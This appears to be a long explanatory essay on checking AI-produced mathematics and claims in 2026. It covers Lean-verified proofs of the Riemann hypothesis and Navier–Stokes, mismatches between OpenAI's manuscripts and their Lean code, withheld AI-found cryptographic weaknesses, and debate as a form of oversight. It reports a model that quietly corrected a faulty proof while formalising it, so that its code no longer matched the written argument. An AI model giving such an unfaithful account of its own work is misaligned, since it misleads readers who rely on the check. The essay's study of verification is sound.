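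Alpöge and another of the company's mathematicians, Ralph Furman, studied the argument and wrote a shorter version for experts. Two outside specialists, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, also examined the paper. They were well placed to do so because the proof combines recent work by Goldston and others with a paper from 2000. Claude and another staff member produced a Lean version that passes Comparator, and Anthropic published transcripts of the work. This result had a formal proof, expert readers and a record of how it was produced, whereas the November release had only a formal proof on its first day.

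In October OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that all the zeros lie to the left of some line short of 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since worked through the proof, including Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses. Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

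The full hypothesis implies both earlier theorems, so the November proof confirms them and leaves the statements themselves with little value. Their proofs still matter because people understand them and can try the same arguments on other problems.

### Knowledge or deference

Benjamin Friedman regards belief in a Lean certificate as an appeal to authority. In Proofs and Prompts, he draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who accepts nothing unless compelled. Lean does the sceptic's checking relentlessly. But human sceptics also change their own minds by trying to refute a claim, and Friedman thinks a certificate leaves this out. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle three times will fail, and will come to see why it can cross at most twice. Nobody gains anything similar from learning that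 con-leche accepted a file. De Toffoli and Duede have the same loss in mind when they call the Riemann proof an empty triumph.

Mathematicians routinely rely on colleagues to judge a proof, but usually at least one of those colleagues has understood the argument. In November they relied instead on people who understood one line of Lean and on several programs that anyone could run. For deciding only whether the result is true, this is better evidence than a referee's report, because a reader with a powerful enough machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat Sutherland's fastest check in under four minutes, while nobody can rerun a referee's months of thought.

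Events on the same day support this. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had already spent months on the draft, but Vakil noted in his post that other readers, helped by AI models, were reporting problems within hours. Readers could follow Masullo's argument but could not be sure it was right, whereas they could be sure Alpöge's was right but could not follow it.

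Knowing that the Riemann hypothesis is true is enough to remove the condition from the many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming it, including Schoenfeld's bound on the error in counting primes. Alpöge expects the proof's method to settle a still broader version of the hypothesis, but the certificate covers only the five theorems in the code. To judge whether the method extends further, someone has to understand why it works.

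Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that a written proof can differ from the Lean code that supposedly verifies it. Torres notes that this cannot happen when the code is the only proof. The written accounts that mathematicians are now producing could still differ from the code.

### What people can read so far

On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth the length of the original, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, found that Lean's kernel and all the independent checkers shipped with Lean accept the compact edition (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Because the new proof is a rewrite of the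 original, the two are not independent evidence, but the drop in length shows that much of the original was unnecessary.

The proof's outline is now fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Naskręcki, 2026) divides it into three steps. The first is an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes. Over long stretches of numbers x, these sums stay below x raised to an exponent only slightly greater than 1/2. The second step shows that a zero to the right of the line would push the sums above this limit, so there can be no such zero. If its real part were 0.7, for example, the sums would have to reach roughly x^0.7 somewhere in those stretches. When x is a trillion, that is about 250 million, while x^0.5 is only a million. The third step rules out zeros to the left. Zeros off the line come in pairs on opposite sides of it, so a zero with real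 part 0.3 would have a partner at 0.7, which the second step excludes.

Nearly all the difficulty is in proving the upper limit. The proof does this by building long chains of theta lifts, which turn highly symmetric functions of one kind into functions of another kind. For sums up to x, a chain has about √x links. Naskręcki reports that two kernels have separately checked the deduction from the upper limit to the Riemann hypothesis. Readers can therefore concentrate on the proof of the upper limit, which uses much less familiar mathematics than the deduction.

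Rubinstein wrote a 265-page working guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the hypothesis from the upper limit, then reduces the limit to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. Hundreds of mathematicians attended Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge on 1 December, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The next day, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, but it also leaves the key arithmetic bound unproved. Rubinstein's and Holtz's accounts both still depend on the Lean code for that part of the argument.

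## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and its 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September 2026 with both a 166-page manuscript and a Lean version, whereas readers of the Riemann proof at first had only code. A reader could learn the argument from the manuscript and rely on Lean for its correctness, but only if both contained the same argument. On 6 October the company released another 722 manuscripts at once, about 42 per cent of them with Lean proofs, and mathematicians had to work out what Lean had checked in each case.

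### A singularity under a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Engineers use them to design aircraft, but nobody knew whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official description of the problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one would settle it. In A and B, a flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, while in C and D, a flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on it. A and C are about fluid that fills all of space, and B and D are about fluid in a pattern that repeats in every direction.

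OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof of statements C and D. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inwards and stretches until its speed becomes infinite, although its energy stays finite.

The hard part is keeping the force smooth. The equations give the force needed to produce any chosen flow, but if the flow blows up, the force usually does too. As a simplified example, suppose the speed v obeys dv/dt − v² = f, where f is the force. The speed v = 1/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1. At t = 0.9, v is 10, while dv/dt and v² are both 100, so they cancel and no force is needed. With friction, the equation becomes dv/dt − v² + v = f, and the same motion needs a force of 10 at t = 0.9 and an infinite force at t = 1. OpenAI's agents found a flow in which the growing terms of the Navier–Stokes equations,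 including friction, cancel closely enough to leave a smooth force.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the strategy that made this possible. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they built singular flows by combining infinitely many smooth layers. Each layer needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so their results did not solve the prize problem.

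The Lean theorem matches C and D. According to OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the theorem states that for every positive viscosity there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution lasts forever. In the version for all of space, the solutions ruled out are those whose energy stays bounded. The theorem leaves open A and B, the versions without a force, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) notes that most people mean these when they speak of the Navier–Stokes problem. *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) already proposes criteria for searching for blowup without a force. OpenAI's announcement clearly mentions the force, so it is accurate by Clay's rules, but someone who reads only that AI has solved the problem could easily think that the unforced question is closed. The company says it does not intend to claim the prize.

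### Where the paper and the code differ

When an AI model turns a written proof into Lean, it typically revises its code until Lean accepts it. Bastounis and colleagues point out that this tests whether the code proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the written argument. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The model returned code that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the code, so anyone who took that as evidence for the written proof would have been misled.

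In OpenAI's case the differences between the manuscript and the code are subtler. Lemma 8.6 of the manuscript bounds the solution of an equation in terms of how sharply the input varies. To control the solution's first m derivatives, the manuscript uses the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the code uses the first m + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker estimate than the lemma states.

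A rough count suggests that the manuscript's estimate is fine. The proof breaks the input into waves. If the first m + 4 derivatives are bounded, a wave of frequency k has a height of at most about 1/kᵐ⁺⁴. Solving the equation multiplies this by at most about k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by kᵐ, which leaves at most about 1/k³. The number of waves with frequency near k is proportional to k, so together they contribute at most about 1/k², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is finite. The code uses one more derivative than it needs. This does no harm because the input is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order.

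The other mismatch is in the step showing that two solutions with the same starting conditions and force must be identical. The theorem is that no lasting smooth solution exists, so its proof needs this step to rule out solutions other than the one shown to blow up. The manuscript uses a published theorem to bound a term involving pressure. The code uses a simpler fact instead and arrives at a different bound that is hard to compare with the manuscript's.

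Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They rightly conclude that the manuscript still needs the same refereeing as any other. This matters because mathematicians reuse lemmas as well as theorems. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), a paper by other researchers, already refers readers to sections and appendices of OpenAI's manuscript. Someone who borrows the estimate with m + 4 derivatives cannot cite the Lean code as evidence for it.

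The researchers also argue that faithful translation into Lean is in general harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is less relevant here, because a reader can compare one lemma with one piece of code even if no program can handle every possible text. GPT-6 Astra described each of the two mismatches in just over three minutes, but the prompts had told it where to look and what to suspect. The researchers say that the manual checking was delicate and took a long time.

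### The rumour and the provenance of the proof

According to OpenAI, its staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and began running a new model on all those still open. They gave statements A, B, C and D to separate groups of agents. Nearly 100 agents working on an easier problem then showed that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up with no outside force. The staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result, and used the company's coding tool to pass useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof after 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that the computing cost several million dollars.

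The rumour was about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who later released the Riemann proof. In August they had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, with help from several companies' models, including OpenAI's. Quanta reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's staff or agents might have benefited from that work. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied his allegations. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody accessed user data to solve the problem. It considers it unlikely, but "cannot rule out", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. It acknowledges that they solved the forced Euler problem first.

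The theorem is true whichever account is right, but a system that finds the forced route by itself has done more than one that picked up a hint in training. OpenAI gave its agents all four statements, which is some evidence that the rumour did not steer them to C and D. Logs of what the agents read could strengthen this evidence, but they would not show what the model saw in training, as Google's team found when it investigated the olympiad problem on Erdős's list. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the wider question of whether researchers can trust an AI company's tools with unpublished work.

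Such competition also affects what people publish. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observes that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow.

### Uncredited ideas in the August results

Complaints about credit began before the Navier–Stokes proof. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results from an early version of Astra, each with a Lean certificate, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The original text of OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* said the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports objections to two of the ten results.

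One of these results improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the manuscript presented that argument as original. He said this pointed to research misconduct.

The other gives an example of a group that simpler groups cannot approximate in a particular way, which settles a long-standing question. The proof's key step combines ideas from two papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit these ideas in the manuscript, but he blamed the company's publicity for suggesting that people had made no progress.

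Miller objects to the manuscript, while Fournier-Facio objects mainly to an overclaim in the announcement, like the one about Erdős problems the previous October. Neither says that a theorem is false, and a Lean certificate would be the same whether or not the manuscript cited its sources. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards generally expected of human mathematicians. It changed the wording of the announcement and planned small updates to the manuscript.

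Willison (2026) also noted that the company had said how little it spent on solving the ten problems, but not how many other problems it had spent similar sums on without success.

### What mathematicians asked for and what OpenAI released

On 21 September OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the Navier–Stokes model had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. The company had not yet published the proofs. It had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group of nine, known as AGMAI. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that members are unpaid and free to speak publicly about anything except confidential information.

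AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. It recommends that companies stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Because they probably won't, it also sets out how they should release results that nobody yet understands. A week later, OpenAI released its results and said it had drawn on these recommendations.

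| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI provided in October |
|---|---|
| The prompts for each result | Prompts for ten results |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Summaries for the same ten |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates of computing used, averaging about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | The number attempted, about 4,000 |
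| Lean proofs where possible | Lean proofs for about 42 per cent |
| A repository that no AI company controls | The company's own repository on GitHub |
| A thorough search for related ideas, with citations | A commitment to better citations in future releases |
| Money for understanding the results, distributed by independent institutions | Plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

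The right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). *From Solvers to Research* describes a fuller record for another 2026 AI result, on whether loops can cover every link of a network exactly twice. The record includes the prompt, the proof, a human exposition and a fixed version of the Lean code.

Reporting the number of attempts was a clear improvement on August. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI sorted the results into 372 groups, so the model produced something worth releasing on about 9 per cent of its problems. OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372, or about 234, about 6 per cent of the problems attempted. Leech and colleagues note that an earlier announcement gave a success rate of 45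 per cent. Such rates mean little unless readers know how OpenAI chose the problems.

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This makes human steering a smaller concern than it was for Navier–Stokes. But outsiders have the prompts for only ten results and cannot run the model, so they cannot confirm that the others were produced this way.

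The importance of the results is also uncertain. Leech and colleagues say the results include 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, but AI models ranked the problems.

### How one sign error removed three manuscripts

On 7 October, less than a day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was about Weil classes, a standard test case for the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium problem.

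A wrong sign can invalidate a proof because proofs often need terms to cancel. For example, a proof might rely on 5 − 5 being zero, but if the minus should have been a plus, the total is 10. Any construction that needs a zero there fails, even if every later step is correct.

None of the three had a Lean proof, and Lean would have rejected the faulty step. OpenAI had warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*). By 10 October another 14 manuscripts had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2 per cent, had known errors after four days, but nobody could have read more than a small part of the collection by then.

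Errors can spread further in a collection like this because its manuscripts build on one another. One gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either by 10 October. Mathematicians usually build on papers that other people have had time to read, but here a reader who wants to trust the proof also has to check the two manuscripts it depends on.

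### Lech's conjecture and its Lean file

The Lean code that comes with a manuscript may prove something other than its main theorem. Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena on 12 November, counted 290 results with Lean code and found that in around 38 of them the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. His example is manuscript 194, which claims to prove a conjecture that Christer Lech made in 1960.

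The conjecture is about multiplicity, a number that measures how far a shape is from being smooth at a point. For a curve through the origin, the multiplicity at the origin is the lowest degree of any term in the curve's equation. A smooth point has multiplicity 1. The curve y² = x³ has a sharp point at the origin, where its multiplicity is 2 because its lowest-degree term is y².

Lech conjectured that when one shape lies over another in a "flat" way, the multiplicity of the upper shape is at least that of the lower one. In simple cases, flat means that every point of the lower shape has the same number of points above it, counting repeats. The curve y² = x³ is flat over the x-axis because each x has two complex values of y, which coincide at x = 0. The multiplicity at the origin is 1 on the axis and 2 on the curve, consistent with the conjecture.

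The conjecture would be false without the flatness condition. The formulas x = t² and y = t³ place a smooth line of values t over the same curve, and the line has multiplicity 1 while the curve has multiplicity 2 at its sharp point. This does not contradict the conjecture because the arrangement is not flat: one value of t lies above each ordinary point of the curve, but the value above the sharp point counts twice.

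Manuscript 194 claims to prove Lech's conjecture in every dimension and without the usual restrictions on the algebra. The main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the manuscript, not the conjecture itself, though Buzzard calls this result an impressive achievement already.

Mechanical checks would not reveal the gap, because the challenge file also states Corollary 5.4. The code could compile, use only Lean's standard axioms and match that file exactly. Volunteers wrote the challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis, but here OpenAI supplied the manuscript, the challenge file and the proof, so someone has to compare the code with the manuscript.

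The company did not claim that the code proved the conjecture, and Buzzard's impression is that it published while some of the Lean work was unfinished. But Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge, says OpenAI counted 300 formalized "top-line results" among the 719 remaining manuscripts. A reader who saw that figure and a Lean file beside manuscript 194 could reasonably conclude that Lean had checked the conjecture. AGMAI had asked for machine-readable links between written results and formal ones. If each link named the exact theorem that Lean had checked, even readers who don't know Lean could see how it differed from the written result.

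### Who does the checking

Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the computing for an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. Most of the work of checking the results falls on people outside the company. If a specialist needed one week for each of the roughly 420 manuscripts without Lean proofs, reading them all would take about eight years of specialist time, and a week of a specialist's pay would often exceed the cost of producing the result. More than three dozen mathematicians gave The Verge their reactions, and according to Signal Desk they used words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal".

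Lean reduces this effort, but it doesn't help find earlier work or explain an idea. AGMAI therefore wants companies to search the literature and produce readable versions before they publish, since their models can do much of this. It also wants them to fund the slower work of understanding, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a late October meeting of 32 mathematicians, adds that universities must change what they reward. At present, a young mathematician who spends a year explaining a machine's proof may have little to show a hiring committee.

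The best-known results, such as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis and the matrix procedure with exponent 9/4, quickly attracted readers. The release proves a form of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that no zero of the zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own zeta function, and other people reran the check within days.

The rest of the collection had received much less attention. In mid-November Buzzard wrote that, for many of the manuscripts, nobody had yet systematically compared the statements, compiled the code and run the other tests he recommends. He had no reason to expect the manuscripts to fail, and nothing prevented anyone from running the tests.

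## The December 2026 cryptography findings: claims whose evidence is withheld

Anyone with enough time can check OpenAI's October manuscripts, but outsiders cannot check the results that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December 2026. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

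### What each party said and what it had seen

The companies said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but uses different mathematics, and is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The companies also said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public, and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

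Three days earlier, the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects US ones, had advised operators of the most sensitive government systems to "immediately accelerate" the same move. NSA (2026) cited discoveries by AI companies and existing concerns about quantum computing, and said that together they pose a significant threat. But Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report a joint statement in which the NSA and two other agencies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, because the NSA was advising people whose equipment lasts a long time and may be impossible to update, so a weakness that nobody can exploit this year still matters to them. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, instead presents the statements as a disagreement within the government.

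Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), went further on 3 December and told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer.

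The Financial Times reported that the findings had not compromised RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. It relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026).

| Who | What they said | Access to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Some current cryptography has mathematical weaknesses | Yes, each to its own findings |
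| NSA | The discoveries affect some systems in use | Yes, from the companies |
| NCSC | The discovery is new and valid | Some, from the US through classified channels |
| Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare | It is "a big deal" | A briefing, of unknown detail |
| The Financial Times' two sources | RSA-2048 is not compromised | Unknown |
| Academics and bloggers | Various explanations | None |

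*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an outside cryptographer who used the official advice to infer a list of the algorithms that were probably affected. But Eamonn Postlethwaite of King's College London said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to breaking news from tech companies* that nothing public made any explanation more plausible than another.

The statements in the table are less independent than they look. The NCSC learned of the discovery from the US, which had learned of it from the companies. In the remarks Martin quotes, Whitehouse did not say whether British mathematicians had worked through the method or accepted an American assessment. The companies made their discoveries separately, but they have not said they found the same weakness, so neither has clearly replicated the other's work.

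### Confidential review

Experts can inspect a method in private and publish only their verdict. Anthropic had arranged this kind of review a few weeks earlier for different findings, about the lattice problems that underlie several post-quantum standards. On 16 November it sent the results to several cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported on 29 November that the group had launched amid online rumours of AI breakthroughs.

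A day later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reported that Anthropic had found a quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and that the computation it needs grows much more slowly than expected as the problems get larger. But against the standards as people use them, the attack needs vastly more computation than known attacks. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for it to break the smallest versions. A reader who had heard only that the attack was valid could have misjudged the danger.

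Anthropic also published the lattice results, so other cryptographers can check CIRG's verdict. Outsiders can't check the verdict on the December findings, and the public version is little more than Whitehouse's two adjectives. The agencies could say who examined the work, what they confirmed and whether they ran an attack, without revealing the method. Readers would still have to trust the reviewers, but they would know what the reviewers had vouched for.

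### Challenges set by someone else

In a challenge, a tester sets a problem that should be unsolvable without the claimed ability, and the claimant returns only the answer. In a toy version of RSA, the tester picks a secret number below 33, say 7, cubes it to get 343, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 13. The tester publishes 33 and 13, and the claimant has to recover the 7. Anyone can check that 7³ = 10 × 33 + 13, but the answer doesn't show how the claimant found it. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 33, and the chance of doing so five times in a row is about 1 in 39 million.

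The tester has to choose the secret, because a claimant who chose it could start with 7 and calculate 13 without any special ability. The problem must also be too large for known methods. Anyone can try all the numbers below 33, but RSA-2048 uses a 617-digit number.

In September 2026, Stephen Weis factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number, after using Claude to adapt existing software for graphics chips. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the run took ten days and about 30 chip-years of computing. Running the adapted program on more than 1,000 chips produced the factors, so they are not evidence of a new weakness in RSA. RSA-2048 is much larger, and by the usual formula for the best published method, factoring it would take tens of billions of times as much work.

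Breaking a full-sized challenge would be excellent evidence that an attack works in practice, but some attacks can't be tested this way. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two such attacks. One is on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and the other is on a shortened version of the cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of HAWK and anyone could try the code. The AES attack was a subtler speed-up and harder to check. A Lean proof can help in such cases, once experts have checked its statement.

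Anthropic could describe both attacks openly because neither affected systems in use. For the December findings, a public challenge would reveal which algorithm was weak. A government could set one privately, but outsiders would have to trust its report of the outcome.

### Dated commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets someone prove later what they had written by a certain date. The claimant runs a document through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fingerprint of 64 characters. The fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same fingerprint. A company could therefore publish the fingerprint of its findings now and the findings once people have changed their systems. Anyone could then recompute the fingerprint and confirm that the company had not altered the findings.

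The document should include a long random string. Otherwise outsiders could compute the fingerprints of likely texts, such as "algorithm A is broken" and "algorithm B is broken", until one matched.

Commitments from both companies would later show what each had by a given date and whether they had found the same weakness. They would not show that an attack works, because a company can fingerprint a false document too. A company could also commit to several contradictory documents and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. Still, a commitment takes almost no effort and does not help attackers, but the joint statement does not include one.

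### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a colour-blind tester holds a red ball and a green ball that look identical to her, and a claimant says they are different colours. She puts them behind her back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks the claimant whether she swapped them. Someone who could not tell the balls apart would answer correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts. The tester becomes confident that the balls differ, but still does not know which is red.

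A team at Google used this technique in spring 2026 for a sensitive result. Experts have long known that a large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, among other things. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reported circuits that would do so with roughly a tenth of the resources of the best earlier designs. The team published the sizes of the circuits but withheld the designs.

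To support the claim, the team wrote a program that runs the main component of a secret circuit on 9,000 test inputs and checks the answers. They then published a zero-knowledge proof that the program had accepted a component of the stated size, along with a SHA-256 commitment to the secret circuit. The test inputs are computed from the circuit, so the team could not simply pick easy ones.

These tests rule out a badly broken circuit but not a slightly faulty one. A circuit that is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs has a 0.99⁹⁰⁰⁰ chance of passing all 9,000 tests, which is less than 1 in 10³⁹. One that is wrong on 0.1 per cent would pass about once in 8,000 tries. A cheat could keep trying, because each trivial change to the circuit produces new test inputs. Babbush and colleagues claim only that the component works on most inputs, which is enough for the attack.

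The proof also covers less than the headline result. It shows that the team has a circuit for one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve, which accounts for most of the computing resources needed. Estimating the resources for the whole attack requires a further argument. The estimate that the attack would need fewer than half a million physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, also depends on assumptions about future hardware.

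Anthropic or OpenAI could in principle prove in the same way that it has a program that breaks a particular scheme, or a Lean proof of a theorem about one. But readers have to know what is being proved, so the proof would have to name the scheme. Google lost little by naming its scheme, because everyone already knew that quantum computers threatened elliptic curves, but in the December case the name of the scheme is part of the secret.

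Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a related technique for proving that a response came from a particular model the provider had committed to. Such a proof could show that an unreleased model wrote the description of an attack, but not whether the attack works or how many attempts failed first.

### The arguments for secrecy and for scrutiny

The main argument for secrecy is that cryptography takes a long time to replace. Babbush and colleagues note that researchers usually keep ordinary software flaws secret for a few months, but often wait longer when a flaw is hard to fix. Britain's timetable gives organisations until the end of 2030 to move their highest-priority systems to new cryptography. If the companies published their methods now, attackers could use them against everyone who had not yet moved. A capable rival would know where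 to look from the name of an algorithm alone.

The companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. This is a good reason to do the research, but if she is right, withholding the weaknesses only gives defenders time until adversaries find them too.

Wider scrutiny would help people decide which cryptography to trust next. Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, argued in July that there could be no better time for AI to become good at public cryptanalysis, because the world is now moving to new algorithms. Algorithms that survive this scrutiny would deserve more confidence. The joint statement also says that systems earn trust by surviving attacks, but outsiders gain no confidence from attempts they never hear about. The companies say that their findings do not affect the post-quantum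 standards, but this does not establish that their models attacked those standards and failed. CIRG asks AI companies to report what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

Withholding evidence can also cause alarm. When someone on X asked Prince whether RSA-2048 had been broken, he replied that there were worse things, then deleted the post. Bitcoin fell by about 15 per cent at one point on 3 December, although no public evidence showed that the findings could be used against its wallets. Babbush and colleagues had warned in the spring that unsubstantiated claims can themselves damage a currency that depends on public confidence.

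### What an outsider can conclude

It is reasonable to believe the companies found something real. They are bringing forward an expensive change to their own systems, and their reputations would suffer if the details, once released, did not support the claim. The NSA's advice is also some evidence, because an agency that reads foreign communications makes its own work harder when it urges the world to abandon weak cryptography. These reasons are much weaker support than the Riemann proof had within a day, when anyone could run the checks.

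Novelty is harder to judge in cryptography than in most fields because part of the record is secret. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the RSA system in 1973, but the public learned of it only in 1997. Whitehouse's agency is part of GCHQ, so he may be better placed than an academic to call a discovery new, but he can't know what every other country's codebreakers know. The report about RSA-2048 deserves less weight than his remarks because it is anonymously sourced and readers can't tell what the sources saw.

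Organisations do not need to resolve these questions before acting. Postlethwaite listed several possible reasons for the announcements and pointed out that moving to post-quantum cryptography would make sense under any of them. Anyone who wants to use the findings as evidence of what AI can do needs to know much more. The joint statement says that researchers found the weaknesses while testing models, which leaves open how much of the work the models did.

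## Debate, teaching and expert review: can a weaker judge check a stronger model?

Outsiders cannot check the December cryptography findings because the evidence is secret. Many other claims rest on public evidence but cannot be settled by a proof or quick experiment. For example, a model may argue that one safety proposal deserves a year's work more than another, or that some measurements support one mechanism over its rival. The person judging the argument may understand the subject less well than the model.

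Researchers have tried to help weaker judges check a stronger model by having a second model argue against it, and by teaching people some of what the model knows. To test whether this works, researchers need questions whose answers they already know, so most of the evidence comes from reading tests, puzzles and games.

### How a debate works

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a method of oversight. Two models defend opposite answers, and each wins by persuading a weaker judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that a true answer is easier to defend against an able opponent than a false one.

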